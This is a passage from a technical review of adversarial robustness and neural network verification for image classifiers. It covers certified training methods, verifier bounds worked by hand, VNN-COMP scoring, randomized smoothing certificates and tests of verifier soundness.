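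Generated images have since become a common source of additional data. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict robustness from network size and the amount and quality of data. They found that earlier leading networks had used more computation than their robustness required, and surpassed those networks with 20% less training computation. Their best network is the WideResNet-94-16 at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list.

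The formulas predict that accuracy under AutoAttack will level off at about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated from a small test with people that human accuracy on images altered this way would level off at a similar point, because some of the images no longer match their original labels. If so, the usual budget of 8/255 is slightly too large to assume that no allowed change alters the right answer.

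Weight averaging replaces the final weights with an average over many updates. This smooths out fluctuations between checkpoints, which can give a method that uses averaging an advantage over one that doesn't. Tuning effort is harder to equalise because papers often don't report it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes experiments on ordinary training in which the ranking of optimisers changed with how much each was tuned. The best evidence on tuning for robustness comes from certified training.

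### Certified training and interval bounds

In its original form, certified training lowers an upper bound on the loss everywhere in the ball, instead of the loss at the points an attack finds. Most current methods compute this bound with interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal and colleagues developed for training in 2018.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) tracks a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints c and half-widths r, and the layer computes Wx + b, its outputs have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) gives the example y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, the ReLU output between 0 and 2, and y between 0 and 2, which proves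 that y is never negative for these inputs.

The limits are valid but often loose. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always zero, but for x between −1 and 1 the method gives limits of −1 and 1, because it treats the two terms as independent. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer. At the output, the program finds the smallest lead the true label could have over each other label within the limits, and computes the loss from these leads. The result, called the verified loss, is at least as high as the true worst-case loss.

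Training on this bound alone restricts the network so much that accuracy suffers. Three later methods try to reduce the damage:

- *CROWN-IBP* uses tighter bounds, made of straight lines, for the final output.
- *SABR* first runs PGD, then applies intervals only to a small box around the point that PGD found.
- *MTL-IBP* minimises α × verified loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss, where the adversarial loss is the loss at the point that PGD found. Setting α to 1 gives plain IBP, and setting it to 0 gives adversarial training.

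SABR and MTL-IBP do not minimise a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. A low training loss therefore does not prove that the network is robust, and a verifier has to certify the trained network.

### Certified training after fairer tuning

Mao and colleagues trained new networks with each of the main methods, using the same convolutional architecture, CNN7, and certified them all with the same verifier. Earlier papers had often copied their competitors' results, even though the verifiers and time limits differed. The published code also had faults in batch normalisation, which rescales signals by their mean and spread within a batch of images. In some programs these statistics changed between parts of a single training step, so the clean and robust losses were effectively computed on slightly different networks.

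Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned each method with an automatic search. They tried 300 combinations of settings for each method and benchmark, and looked for the Pareto front, the combinations that no other beats on both clean and certified accuracy. The search used a fast verifier, and a complete verifier then checked the best candidates. They also retrained networks with previously published settings and obtained results similar to those in the original papers, so their gains probably don't come from the new code.

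The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 2024 results are from CTBench, and the 2026 results are the points Kaulen and colleagues picked from their fronts to compare with CTBench.

| Budget and method | Earlier papers (%) | Retuned, 2024 (%) | Retuned, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| 2/255, CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
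| 2/255, SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| 2/255, MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| 8/255, IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| 8/255, CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| 8/255, SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| 8/255, MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the advantage of recent methods over IBP shrinks considerably at large perturbation budgets. At 8/255, MTL-IBP led IBP in certified accuracy by only 0.47 points in the earlier papers and by 0.13 in the 2024 results, and IBP is slightly ahead in the 2026 results. MTL-IBP still has higher clean accuracy, by about three points. At 2/255, the newer methods are much better even after tuning, and MTL-IBP still leads IBP by more than eight points in certified accuracy.

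CROWN-IBP's results changed most. Its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 9.3 points below MTL-IBP's in the earlier papers and 3.6 points below in 2026. Tuning may not explain the whole change, because CTBench used loss fusion, a faster variant of CROWN-IBP that Kaulen and colleagues left out on CIFAR-10 after finding that it generally gave worse results. CTBench also applied weight averaging only to some methods, including MTL-IBP, so its comparison was not fully equal either.

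Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Kaulen and colleagues trained their selected configurations with three seeds each and found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points. They treat differences of more than 0.5 points from earlier results as significant, but this threshold is too low. If the results of two methods each have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so it must exceed about 1.4 points to be significant at the 5% level. By that standard, the 2026 results show no significant differences in certified accuracy among the four methods at 8/255, or between SABR and MTL-IBP at 2/255.

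The 2026 results are also somewhat too high because the search used the test set to choose settings, as is common in this field. Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search for CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images as a validation set, and the fronts were worse at both budgets. They take this as evidence that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance, though part of the drop may instead come from training on fewer images.

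Choosing settings with a fast verifier risks missing the best ones. Among the ten MTL-IBP configurations on the front at 2/255, the rank correlation between fast and complete certification was only 0.33, so the fast score was a poor guide to which was best. At 8/255, the correlation was 0.98. These correlations cover only configurations that the search had already selected, which tend to be close together. Still, they suggest that an engineer should check several leading candidates with the complete verifier, not just the top one.

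A comparison can also go wrong when the training budgets differ. In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) report verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 58% with PGD training and 0% with IBP at a budget of 0.008, and conclude that IBP fails on complex data. However, they trained the PGD network at 8/255 and the IBP network at 2/255, almost exactly the largest budget they tested. CTBench also certified 55.99% of CIFAR-10 test images for an IBP network at 2/255, so IBP doesn't generally fail on that dataset.

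Their MNIST results have a more serious problem. The IBP network's verified accuracy rises from 18% at a budget of 0.01 to 78% at 0.08, but a proof for the larger ball also covers the smaller one, so the true figure cannot rise with the budget. Each result comes from 512 random images, far too many for sampling error to explain the difference, so at least one of the two must be wrong.

### The gap to ordinary networks

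Papers on robust training usually compare a new network with earlier robust networks, which doesn't show how much clean accuracy networks lose by being made robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates this loss for 186 networks on RobustBench. Its accuracy gap is the clean accuracy of the robust network minus that of an ordinary, or "vanilla", reference network. A gap of −8 means the robust network misclassifies eight more unaltered images in every hundred than the reference network does.

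The gap depends heavily on the reference. Bunzel used the best and median entries on public lists of ordinary classifiers, the best entry up to the year the robust network appeared, and an ordinary network with the same architecture. For about half the networks, no accuracy was available for the exact architecture, so he used a related architecture instead. The table gives the mean gaps in percentage points.

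| Benchmark | Networks | Best reference | Median reference | Same or related architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The averages include many old networks, but for the ten most robust networks on the main CIFAR-10 list, the gap to the best reference is only 5.9 points. Comparing each network with the best entry from its own year hardly changes the results, because ordinary classifiers were already close to their current best on CIFAR-10 by 2019.

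Some of the reference accuracies are doubtful. The most robust CIFAR-100 network has a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a reported gap of −20.21 points to its substitute, WideResNet-40-8, which implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%. WideResNet-40-8 reaches this accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the related WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75%, so Bunzel probably used the figure for the wrong dataset. The gap of −14.0 is more reliable for CIFAR-100, although it covers only ten networks. Bunzel also tried to exclude reference networks trained on additional data, but this doesn't seem to have worked. The best ImageNet reference accuracy is 91.0% with or without the exclusion, and CoCa, the network Bunzel names for this figure, was trained on billions of additional images.

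Even between identical architectures, a gap in clean accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. About a quarter of the robust networks on the main CIFAR-10 list used additional data, which can raise clean accuracy and hide part of the drop caused by adversarial training. The ordinary networks also came from other projects with their own training recipes, as Bunzel acknowledges.

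CTBench allows a more controlled comparison because Mao and colleagues trained the same CNN7 architecture in several ways. With ordinary training, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.27%. PGD training reduced this by 2.6 points at a budget of 2/255 and by 12.6 points at 8/255. MTL-IBP reduced it by 12.5 and 37.0 points at the same budgets, but the verifier certified 64.41% and 35.41% of the test images, respectively, for the MTL-IBP networks. For the PGD networks, it certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Mao and colleagues record this as a certified accuracy of about zero, but with only ten images, the share it could certify could be as high as 26%.

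## Measuring robustness with verifiers and statistical certificates

A verifier supplies the lower bound on robust accuracy. For an image with true label y, the quantity it needs is the smallest lead that y has over any other label anywhere in the ε-ball:

m\* = min_{x′ in the ball} min_{j≠y} (f_y(x′) − f_j(x′)).

The network is robust on the image exactly when m\* is positive. Kaulen and colleagues note that only the sign of m\* matters, but that computing its exact value is NP-hard. The worst-case running time of every known exact method grows exponentially with the size of the network. Verifiers therefore compute a lower bound on m\*. If the bound is positive, the network is proven robust on the image. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

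### Bounds for a tiny network by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and two labels, A and B:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, z₂ = x₁ − x₂

h₁ = max(0, z₁), h₂ = max(0, z₂)

f_A = 0.25, f_B = h₁ + h₂

The lead of A is m = 0.25 − h₁ − h₂. The image is (0.5, 0.5), its true label is A, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1, so each input may lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

Interval bound propagation, the method behind most certified training, works forward through the layers:

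1. The smallest possible z₁ is 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2 and the largest is 0.2. The limits for z₂ are also −0.2 and 0.2.
2. ReLU replaces the negative limits with zero, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2.
3. Their sum lies between 0 and 0.4, so m lies between −0.15 and 0.25.

The lower limit is negative, so the result is "unknown". The true minimum is 0.05. Intervals miss it because they allow h₁ and h₂ to reach 0.2 together, but h₁ reaches 0.2 only if x₂ is 0.6, and h₂ only if x₂ is 0.4.

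Linear bounds keep track of this connection. Instead of two numbers per unit, the verifier stores straight-line functions of the inputs that lie above and below the unit's output. For z between −0.2 and 0.2, the ReLU curve never rises above the line 0.5z + 0.1, which joins its two end points. Therefore

h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 0.1 + 0.5z₂ + 0.1 = x₁ − 0.3.

The second input has cancelled out. The right-hand side is at most 0.3, so m is at least −0.05. This bound is closer to the true value but still does not prove robustness.

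Branch-and-bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. Once the sign of a unit's input is fixed, the unit outputs either zero or the input itself, so no approximation is necessary.

- If z₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ is at most 0.2, so m is at least 0.05.
- If z₁ ≥ 0, then h₁ = z₁, and the line for h₂ gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.9, which is at most 0.3. The bound on m is still −0.05, so the verifier splits this case again.
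- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and h₁ is at most 0.2, so m is at least 0.05.
- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, then h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 0.2, so m is at least 0.05.

The first, third and fourth cases cover the whole ball, and the bound is positive in each, so the property is true. Splitting makes the method complete. Only units whose input can change sign within the ball need a split, but k such units can require up to 2^k cases, or about 10^15 for 50 units. A larger ε usually means more such units.

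The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these steps on a graphics processor (GPU), as its developers explain in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds, includes the conditions from earlier splits in the calculation, and adds constraints that rule out impossible combinations. Other programs track different shapes through the layers. PyRAT and CORA, for example, use zonotopes. Marabou, the verifier that Casadio and colleagues used, splits cases with techniques from logic solvers and checks them with the simplex algorithm, according to König (2025), *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*.

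The number of splits depends on both what a network computes and how it is written. Relusplitter, a tool by Li and Nguyen, rewrites a network so that more units can change sign, without changing its output for any input. Two networks with identical behaviour can therefore receive different certified accuracies under a time limit.

### Proved, violated and unknown

A "proved" answer means the verifier found a positive bound for every case. A "violated" answer should come with a counterexample. If f_A in the tiny network were 0.15 instead of 0.25, the input (0.6, 0.6) would give A a lead of −0.05, and a verifier could return that input. Many verifiers run an attack such as PGD first, because finding a counterexample makes the slow search for a proof unnecessary. "Unknown" covers everything else, including a loose bound, a time limit, insufficient memory and a layer type the program doesn't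 support.

Certified accuracy counts only the proved images, while the upper bound on robust accuracy also counts the unknown images. An image that the network misclassifies before any perturbation counts as violated, because the image itself is a counterexample. An incomplete method such as interval bound propagation can return only "proved" or "unknown", so the upper bound has to come from a separate attack.

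### Timeouts can leave a ranking open

Ladner and colleagues give unusually full data on this problem. The table covers six networks trained with MTL-IBP, a certified training method. They ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The wide version of CNN7 has more units per layer. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The last column counts every image that timed out as undecided.

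| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Timeouts (%) | Range of robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 66.04–72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 60.28–74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 35.49–36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 34.60–35.92 |
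| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 27.81–30.17 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 28.35–32.36 |

The table doesn't settle which network is more robust in any of the three pairs, because the two networks' ranges overlap in each. At 2/255, the ordinary CNN7 leads by 5.76 points in certified accuracy, normally a large advance, but the wide network has fewer known failures (25.39% of images against 27.38%). If the same share of undecided images is robust for both networks, the wide one is more robust when that share exceeds 74%.

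The share may be high, because counterexamples tend to be much quicker to find than proofs. Ladner and colleagues built a benchmark of 60 images from these six networks, chosen to include many slow ones. On it, SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that runs PGD and then linear bounds without splitting, found 11 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple proved no images robust, while α,β-CROWN proved 27. However, a verifier is also likely to time out on an image whose counterexample is hard to find, so the undecided images may well be less robust than those the verifier has settled.

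Settling timeouts by raising the time limit can take a lot of computing. On the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, the 1,433 timeouts alone took about 400 hours if the images ran one after another. Doubling the limit may settle few of them, because the number of cases the verifier must check can grow exponentially. A limit in seconds also puts larger networks at a disadvantage, since each case takes longer to bound, and makes certified accuracy depend on the hardware. A published figure should therefore come with the number of timeouts, the time limit, the machine and the version of the verifier.

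### The verification competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Its organisers run all the programs themselves. Each benchmark is a set of related instances, and each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks are in ONNX, a common exchange format, and the properties are in VNN-LIB, a language designed for specifying them.

A VNN-LIB file defines what counts as a counterexample. For robustness, this is an input within a given box for which some wrong label scores at least as high as the true one. If a verifier proves that no such input exists, the conditions are unsatisfiable and the network is robust in that box. In the result files, "unsat" therefore means "proved" and "sat" means "violated".

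The 2026 rules were meant to give every team similar resources. Each team chose one of three Amazon cloud machines of equal cost, two with a GPU and one with more processor cores. The time limits for all instances in a benchmark could total at most six hours, enough for 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. However, the organisers' statistics list totals of 11.5 and 15 hours for two of the 24 regular benchmarks.

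A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earned 10 points. A wrong answer lost 150, and "unknown" earned nothing. There was no bonus for speed. For each benchmark, the organisers then divided each tool's points by the highest total and multiplied by 100, so the best tool got 100. A negative total counted as zero. The maximum for the regular track was therefore 2,400.

The table shows five of the thirteen tools. The counts are out of 3,373 instances.

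| Tool | Score | Proved | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Most of the difference between a basic verifier and a good one is therefore in the proofs, where branch-and-bound matters. Vibecheck's two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

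None of these scores measures the robustness of a network. A verifier earns the same 10 points for showing that a network violates a property as for proving that it satisfies one, so it could get full marks on a benchmark of completely fragile networks. Many benchmarks are also unrelated to image robustness, including some on aircraft collision warnings, power grids and database software.

Even on the image benchmarks, the share of proved instances isn't a certified accuracy, because the benchmarks use selected images. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that a simple linear bound could prove robust. The vision transformer benchmark excludes those too, along with images that PGD could break with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. Excluding the easily proved images lowers the share of proofs and excluding the breakable ones raises it, by amounts unrelated to the network's performance on ordinary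 test images.

The scores are also relative. α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of the 60 images from certified networks but received 100 points because no other tool did better. Because each benchmark has equal weight, a single answer can be worth 8.3 points in a benchmark with 12 instances and 0.09 in one with 1,080. Scores from different years aren't on the same scale either. The rules in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, were nearly the same, but that edition had 16 regular benchmarks and a maximum score of 1,600.

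König objects to ranking verifiers mainly because a ranking suggests that one is best at everything. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many instances that the other could not. König also ran eight verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers. Of 2,500 MNIST instances, 2,308 were solved by at least one of the three GPU verifiers, but only 948 were solved by all three. Using several verifiers, and counting an image as proved robust if any sound one succeeds, can therefore give a higher certified accuracy than using one.

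Default settings matter because competitors tune their programs for benchmarks they have seen and often proposed themselves. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track, one of them with collaborators. This doesn't make the results wrong, since other teams voted on which benchmarks to include. But an engineer with a new network and an untuned verifier can expect more "unknown" results than the competitors got.

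### Randomized smoothing

Verifiers analyse a network's weights, so they need more computation for larger networks. Randomized smoothing avoids that analysis by certifying a different classifier, built from the network's predictions on noisy images. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presented the version that most later work uses. Earlier versions certified smaller radii.

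Let f be an ordinary network, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g outputs the label that f is most likely to give when every number in the image receives independent Gaussian noise:

g(x) = the label c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

The standard deviation σ sets the amount of noise. Suppose that f gives the noisy copies label A with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then g outputs A everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

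R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Setting p_B to 1 − p_A gives the simpler formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof compares two clouds of noisy images. An attacker who moves the image by δ moves the whole cloud by δ, but the old and new clouds still overlap, so the share of copies labelled A can fall only so far. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that f, the probability of A falls to

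Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The proof assumes nothing about the architecture of f, so f can be of any size. The radius is also the largest possible for anyone who knows only p_A and p_B.

These probabilities are impossible to compute exactly for a real network, so the certification program estimates them by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate.
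2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit for p_A that exceeds the true value with a probability of at most α = 0.1%.
4. If the limit is above 0.5, return the label and R. Otherwise, abstain.

Suppose that σ is 0.5 and 90,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the label "dog". The observed share is 0.900 and the lower limit is 0.897, so

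R = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.897) = 0.5 × 1.265 = 0.63.

With 99.9% confidence, g labels every image within an ℓ2 distance of 0.63 as a dog. If the program had used 1,000 copies and observed the same share, the limit would be about 0.866 and the radius only 0.55.

The number of samples also limits the radius that can be certified. If all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit for p_A is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, and R is 3.8σ. A classifier that gives every input the same label is robust at any distance, but the program cannot certify it beyond 3.8σ. Certifying 5σ would take about 24 million samples.

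*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that estimating p_B separately can give a larger radius than the simple formula. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.25, the full formula gives a radius of 0.14, while the simple one gives none because p_A is below one half. The simple formula remains popular because it needs only one estimate, which makes the failure probability easy to control.

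Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet with a standard 50-layer residual network, trained on noisy images. The table gives the results on 500 test images, using whichever tested value of σ did best at each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67 | 49 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 37 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 19 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44 | 12 |

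More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the image, so clean accuracy falls. The radii are also small relative to attacks that change every pixel. Changing all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel image by one brightness step moves it an ℓ2 distance of 1.52.

### Statistical and deterministic guarantees

The 99.9% confidence in a smoothing certificate leaves a 0.1% chance that the 100,000 noisy copies were unrepresentative and the program reported too large a radius. If the certificate is valid, it covers every point in the ball, including the ones an attacker would choose. The 99.9% therefore doesn't mean that 99.9% of the ball is safe, which would be a statement about probabilistic robustness.

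Unlike a statistical certificate, a sound verifier's proof has no failure probability, and repeating the computation gives the same result. A statistical certificate's failure probability applies to each image separately, so among 10,000 certificates, up to ten could be invalid on average. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their measure *approximate* certified accuracy, though they found that correcting for these errors made a negligible difference.

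The bigger difference is that a verifier proves something about the network itself, which classifies an image in one run, while smoothing certifies g, which nobody can run exactly. A deployed program has to estimate g's label from a limited number of noisy copies of the image and abstain if the vote is too close. With σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, the program abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also move an image, within the certified radius, to a point where label A gets just over half the votes. The label of g is still A there, but the program will often abstain, so the certificate is a weaker guarantee than it seems for a system that must always give an answer.

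A verifier may need many minutes per image, but the network runs at full speed afterwards. With smoothing, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image, and every later prediction still requires many runs of the network. Their prediction program took 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies of the image.

In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet images. The 2026 competition included an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, so verifiers can now at least attempt networks of that size, although some of the properties tested on it allow only one pixel to change. The two methods also tend to apply to different norms. The Gaussian certificate covers ℓ2 balls, while most competition properties describe boxes, the shape of an ℓ∞ ball.

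Published totals can obscure the difference between proofs and statistical guarantees. Cohen and colleagues plotted a deterministic method's certified accuracy on the same axes as their own approximate certified accuracy, though they labelled the difference. In VNN-COMP, NNV uses a statistical method for some larger networks, and SobolBox can return "unsat" after a search that its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition counts these answers together with proofs.

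### The dispute over average certified radius

Many smoothing papers summarize their results with the average certified radius, which is the mean of R over all test images, with R set to zero where g gives the wrong label or the program abstains. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should stop using it.

Their simplest example has two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always outputs the same label, so it is right on half of the images and p_A is 1. The other correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of each image, so its smoothed version is right on every image. The table gives each classifier's average certified radius. The last row applies the same formula to the usual number of samples.

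| Samples per image | Constant classifier | Classifier with p_A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.90 | 1.26 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice as the number of samples rises, although neither classifier has changed. At 100,000 samples, the useless classifier ranks clearly higher.

This happens because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. With σ = 1 and 100,000 samples, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about 0.7 to its radius. Raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 on a hard image corrects a wrong label and adds the same amount, but raising it only to 0.49 adds nothing.

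Sun and colleagues found this bias in trained networks too. On CIFAR-10, they compared plain training on noisy images with four newer methods. With σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.56 for plain training and between 0.68 and 0.76 for the newer methods. But the newer methods lowered p_A on hard images, and plain training gave g the highest clean accuracy, which is the share of images with p_A above one half. Sun and colleagues then reached the best average certified radius on CIFAR-10 by making three changes to plain training that favour easy images, one of which was to discard the hard ones. Of the 13 smoothing papers they surveyed from major conferences, seven claimed the best results based on average certified radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

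The metric is still a reasonable summary for somebody who values each extra unit of radius equally, because it equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. The constant classifier is also less of a problem on the usual benchmarks than in the two-class example. On CIFAR-10, with ten equally common classes and σ = 0.5, it would score 0.19, far below the 0.56 of plain training. The newer methods also have higher certified accuracy at large radii, so they are the better choice for an application that needs such radii and can tolerate more errors on hard images.

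These points justify reporting the average alongside the full curve, but not ranking by the average alone. The average also depends on the noise level σ. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports that it rises until σ reaches some value between 0.5 and 1.0 and then falls, because heavy noise shrinks the region in which a class can win the vote.

Sun and colleagues propose publishing the distribution of p_A over the test images instead. This shows the hard images that the average hides, and lets readers calculate the certified accuracy at any radius. The distribution suits comparisons at a single noise level, but the same p_A gives four times the radius at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.25. Networks with different noise levels are therefore easier to compare by their curves of certified accuracy against radius, provided that the number of samples and the failure probability are reported.

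## Testing whether the verifiers are right

A program that implements a sound verification method can still report false proofs because of bugs or accumulated rounding errors.

Anyone can check a "violated" answer by running the network on the counterexample. A "proved" answer covers every input in the ε-ball, so running the network on one input can't confirm it. If a "proved" answer is false, a counterexample exists, but known attacks may be unable to find it.

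In VNN-COMP, a false proof loses points only if another tool submits a valid counterexample. This check works poorly on hard instances, where attacks find nothing and only one verifier reports a proof.

### The Marabou case

For the 2023 competition, the α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark of vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to each other. No participant found a counterexample, and the verifier Marabou reported every instance as proved. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *SoundnessBench* that this result later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. The benchmark was unlikely to expose the error because it leaves out nearly all images for which the PGD attack can find a counterexample.

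The same benchmark produced another perfect score in 2026, when a tool called ACT reported all 200 instances as proved. α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. ACT's result lowered α,β-CROWN's score from 100 to 61.5. ACT received no penalty because nobody submitted a counterexample, but Ladner and colleagues include a warning from the benchmark's designers that it may not reveal soundness problems. ACT's answers may be right, but they need an independent check, because on the CIFAR-100 benchmark ACT proved only 35 instances while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

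### Networks with planted counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built a test that doesn't depend on a second tool. They trained networks to mislabel one chosen input in a ball and to withstand attacks everywhere else in it. A verifier that reports such a network as robust throughout the ball must have a bug.

The data are random lists of 10, 25 or 75 numbers between −1 and 1, each with one of two labels, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.2 or 0.5. For each network, Zhou and colleagues drew 20 inputs and planted a counterexample near ten of them. Every number in a planted counterexample differs from the original by at least 98% of the budget, so the point lies close to a corner of the box. The other ten inputs have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that "proved" is always wrong.

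The training loss has two terms. The first pushes the wrong label's score at the planted point above the true label's, with a target lead of only 0.01 because a larger lead would make the counterexample easier for attacks to find. The second is adversarial training on all 20 inputs. The two terms conflict, and correcting the network at the newest attack point tends to undo what it learned at earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on the attack points from the latest 300 epochs together. On average, between 5.8 and 10 out of ten planted counterexamples stayed hidden in the four settings they tested, compared with none when they used only the newest points.

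They then attacked every ball with AutoAttack and with 1,000 restarts of a 5,000-step PGD attack, and kept only the counterexamples that both attacks missed. The final benchmark has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. On two networks they examined more closely, the average distance from a counterexample to the nearest correctly labelled point was below 0.001.

Three of the four verifiers tested reported false proofs. The table gives the number of false proofs for each affected network, calculated from the published percentages. Numbers in brackets are for a version of the verifier that splits the input region instead of the units.

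| Network | ε | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs | 0.5 | 9 | 9 (6) | 9 (3) | 0 |
| Tanh units, 75 inputs | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The errors on the pooling networks came from auto_LiRPA, a library that computes bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. An average-pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the mean of each window. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. When the window moved by a different amount, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Because the two verifiers share this code, both had the same error, and comparing their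 answers would not have revealed it. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weaker evidence the more code they share.

The exact cause of Marabou's false proofs is unknown. Its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program.

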